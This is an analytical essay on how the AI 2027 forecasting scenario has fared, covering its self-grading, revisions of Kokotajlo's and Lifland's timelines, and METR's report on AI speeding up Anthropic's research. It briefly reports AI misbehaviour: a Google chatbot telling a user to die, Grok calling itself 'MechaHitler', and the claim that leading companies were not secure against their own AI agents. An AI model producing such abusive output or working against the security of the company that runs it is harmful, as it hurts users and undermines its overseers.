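| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| How much AI speeds up research on AI software | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about what the authors had assumed for early 2025 |

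The AI Futures Project averaged its fifteen individual predictions within categories and then across them, which gave a pace of 58–66%. A plain average would have given a higher grade, a pace of 75%, with a median of 84%, because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The project sensibly reasoned that computing power shouldn't get nearly half the weight, since the big uncertainty is how capable a given amount of it makes an AI.

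How well the time-horizon forecast has fared depends on which curve is used for comparison. The forecasters chose a typical run of their April 2025 model from those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. METR's measured horizons at 80% success grew at 104% of that run's pace, but at only 66% of the pace of the faulty curve that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as a graph.

In the scenario, coding automation begins to pay off at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to the end of 2027. By the same arithmetic, superintelligence arrives in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

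### Authors as their own examiners

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues chose the measures, estimated the values that nobody publishes and decided how to combine them. They put the underlying spreadsheet online, which helps, and they reported several clear misses. But the estimated speed-up from AI, the measure closest to the heart of the scenario, was also the one they could measure least well. Second Thoughts, a blog, pointed out that by the project's own estimate this speed-up stood at only 17% of what it had predicted, and argued that the 65% mainly reflected things further from real-world ability, such as test scores and data centres. (The critic conceded that revenue had done much better.)

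The AI Futures Project replied to a reader that the low figure was arguably unfair. Before METR ran an experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, the authors had overestimated how much AI helped in early 2025, so they started the scenario from too high a number. AI's usefulness may then have grown a lot during 2025 and still ended the year only at the level they had assumed it started from. This explains the low score, but the starting estimate was still an error, and a forecaster who misjudges the present will usually misjudge when a trend will reach a given level.

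The authors graded the predictions without numbers more leniently. AI 2027 predicted that advertisements for AI agents would feature tasks like ordering a burrito, and the authors marked this correct because OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT agent showed it booking a trip. They marked a passage saying that agents would be impressive but unreliable as broadly accurate, though it's hard to think of an outcome in 2025 that would have made it wrong. They also counted some statements that were already true in April 2025, but admitted that these were easy.

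The forecasters predicted that real use would produce no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters called this a potential counterexample but noted that a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompt. They left the question unresolved because users had prompted only some of the behaviour.

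Readers noticed the difference in strictness. One commenter under the post objected that the authors never said which company had the lead of 0–2 months, and asked how they could grade that prediction. The same commenter would have given a B or B− to the prediction about companies constantly retraining their models, because "frequently" could mean every day or every few months. Another had expected a grade of 75–80% but thought the authors' 65% was fair.

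*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written by someone outside the project, rated the scenario's accuracy more favorably than the scenario's authors did. It found progress roughly one month behind, with every prediction for August 2025 essentially fulfilled by the end of September. That can't be right for SWE-bench Verified, where the best score at the end of the year was 81%, still below the 85% predicted for the summer. A one-month delay is also large over so short a period, since it means five months of the scenario took six months of real time, a pace of about 83%.

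### The regrading of August 2026

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* graded the scenario again and put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with about 75% as the working figure. At 75%, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take 28 months, ending in the summer of 2027.

The AI Futures Project changed the set of predictions it scored between its 65% and 75% figures, so the rise does not measure AI speeding up. It dropped the test-score predictions for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, where it had done well. The project also split the speed-up from AI into separate estimates for public and internal models. It is hard to tell from the two figures how much of the rise these changes explain.

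The scenario's biggest miss was its forecast of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey the forecasters had chosen showed no progress, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI plainly seemed more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but forecasters who grade their own predictions are more likely to question the measure after a miss than after a hit.

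The AI Futures Project judged the early 2026 chapter of AI 2027, on coding automation, "very on-point" and the mid-2026 chapter "more of a miss". In AI 2027, China's government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and is pouring resources into computing power, but the forecasters saw no sign of that. The scenario also has the leading American company secure against organised cybercriminals and disgruntled employees. The forecasters didn't think OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that level, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. The scenario was more accurate about the gap between the two countries' AI, which it put at about six months and one analysis put at about seven. As with Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, the technical predictions held up better than the political ones.

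Outside forecasters surveyed about AI progress in 2025 expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, the same mistake *AI 2027* made. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half, while *AI 2027*'s forecast for OpenAI was only slightly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb was that whatever the leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen, or 33% to 100% of the promised pace. *AI 2027* falls inside that range, so its error was roughly the same kind as the leaders', too fast but not by an enormous amount.

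### How the medians moved

The scenario's dates are fixed, but its authors kept revising their own forecasts. The milestones also changed, so only rows in this table with the same milestone can be compared. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that a company would rather have working alone than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
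| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| With the model of December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | 2027 |

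Both men pushed their forecasts back during 2025. In May, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) added a note to *Timelines Forecast* that feedback had lengthened Lifland's timelines "noticeably but not greatly". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on December 31, made a larger change. It put full coding automation three to five years later than the April model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

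The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026, mostly because of METR's newer data and, in Kokotajlo's case, Opus 4.6. The AI Futures Project also cited the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

The August update moved Kokotajlo's forecast by about seven months and Lifland's by about six. The AXRP interview with Lifland came out on 3 August but reflects his earlier views. In it, he put the leading AI's time horizon at about 14 hours, a figure that probably dates from before METR added Mythos to its chart in May.

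By August the forecasters had stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. For a simple version of the uplift forecast, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. His final median was six months earlier, because the full model also includes AI speeding up its own development.

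The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would imply. But he chose all the inputs himself, and the authors acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate forecasters had reached the same date. Kokotajlo also moved his median one month earlier because of the regrading of *AI 2027*, so the scenario's track record now directly affects his forecast.

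### The revision of November 2026

On 5 November METR published a report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said they now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. They calculated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a speed-up reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

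In February, the speed-up from AI was the measure furthest behind what *AI 2027* had predicted. The December model had moved the forecast dates later, largely because the AI Futures Project had come to expect a smaller speed-up. If METR is right, *AI 2027* was closer to the truth about the speed-up than the project's later, more cautious view.

Outsiders can't easily judge how right METR is. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, one main piece of evidence is that a line through the test scores of all Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and METR admits that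 readers have to trust its judgment more than they should. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points the other way. In OpenAI's data on how its AI performs in everyday research, the length of task it could handle at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* path or METR's chart would imply. Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, and METR's come from Anthropic, so the companies may differ. Both findings could also be true of the same company, because METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to score, and Naam argues that AI lags on messier work.

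### How other forecasters moved

Forecasters who had neither worked at OpenAI nor earned a tournament ranking moved in the same direction in 2026. Redwood Research's post about software tasks raised its probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit under 30%. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra now works at METR, though she did not work on that report. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists soaring revenue and METR's chart among the causes of the year's changes, along with reminders that AI still struggles to run a business. All of this evidence was public, so anyone following AI could react to it.

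FutureSearch's forecasters, who had been the most cautious in April 2025, also moved some way towards the scenario. They had predicted later dates because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention, and had found the scenario far-fetched. A year later FutureSearch found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. It also said that the authors Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic had drifted towards FutureSearch's dates during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" early in 2026.

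The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also revised their forecasts, but in the spring their median for AGI was still in the 2040s. So the AI Futures Project's forecasters responded to much the same news as everyone else, and their dates ended up much earlier mostly because they had started much earlier.

### Good updating or unstable opinions?

On a charitable reading, the forecasters moved their dates later because the evidence supported it. They explained each change in public. Lifland's median for automating coding also moved less than the headlines suggest. It was 2030 in April 2025 and January 2030 in August 2026, though the second forecast used a somewhat easier milestone.

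Less charitable readers will question the usefulness of a forecast that may shift by two years before next spring. Lifland's median was early 2032 in January 2026, but by April it had moved a year and a half earlier. Someone who had started training for a new career based on the January date could then expect a year and a half less to use that training.

If a forecaster already uses all the available evidence, nobody can predict which way the next revision will go, because a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next month should choose it now. The project's three revisions in 2026 all went earlier. This is only weak grounds for suspicion, because if each revision was equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

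The size of a jump can be tested in a similar way. Suppose that in August Lifland gave a 15% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 (an invented figure, but his median was about 2030). A consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities he might hold later, so the chance of his later reaching 50% or more is at most 15/50, or 30%. If he reached 50% in November, the jump was uncommon but not impossible. A forecaster who makes such jumps every year, in both directions, is overreacting.

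The sharper criticism is that the AI Futures Project reacted late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the November revision but thought many people were only catching up. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that others were now overcorrecting. If he's right, the dates forecast in August were too late given what was already public, and an attentive reader could have predicted the next revision.

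Some of the instability comes from the question itself, though, because small changes in any forecaster's beliefs about current AI produce large changes in the predicted year. Another experienced forecaster, commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update, first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking his own numbers more carefully, he found he was close to Lifland and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection.

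### From a near-term result to an AGI date

The uplift calculation shows that a correct prediction for 2026 is weak evidence about the end date. If a sceptic accepts all of Kokotajlo's numbers except the doubling time, and puts that at 8 months instead of 5, the automated coder arrives after 34 months instead of 21. But four months from now, Kokotajlo expects an uplift of about 2.7 and the sceptic about 2.4. The estimates of today's uplift available to Kokotajlo ranged from 1.04 to 4. Measurements that imprecise cannot distinguish the two forecasts, and the gap will not be obvious until most of the wait is over.

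Adjusting the scenario's timeline to match the pace so far also assumes that its later chapters are right about how progress unfolds. AI could automate coding on schedule but then need a new idea to do the rest of research, and a grade of 75% for 2025 and 2026 would not reveal that. The reverse is also possible, as the November revision shows. In its February grading, the AI Futures Project guessed that at the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be highly confident whether a takeoff would start in 2027.

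New data may not narrow the forecast either. The AI Futures Project says another year of evidence should, on average, make the date of an automated coder more certain. But if progress disappoints, the uncertainty spreads over more years, because growth in computing power and staff slows in later years. Lifland's range in August already stretched over decades, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

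If AI agents had made no progress on long tasks after April 2025, that would have been strong evidence against a forecast of AGI by 2028, and anyone who held one should have said so. Agents made a lot of progress, so forecasts of early AGI passed that test. The forecast for 2027 is a harder test because the AI Futures Project now gives it more than even odds and the year ends soon.

Even that test may never happen. Since August, the project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of the forecasters allowed for slowdowns and others didn't. The November post also urges an industry-wide pause. If companies or governments follow that advice and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.
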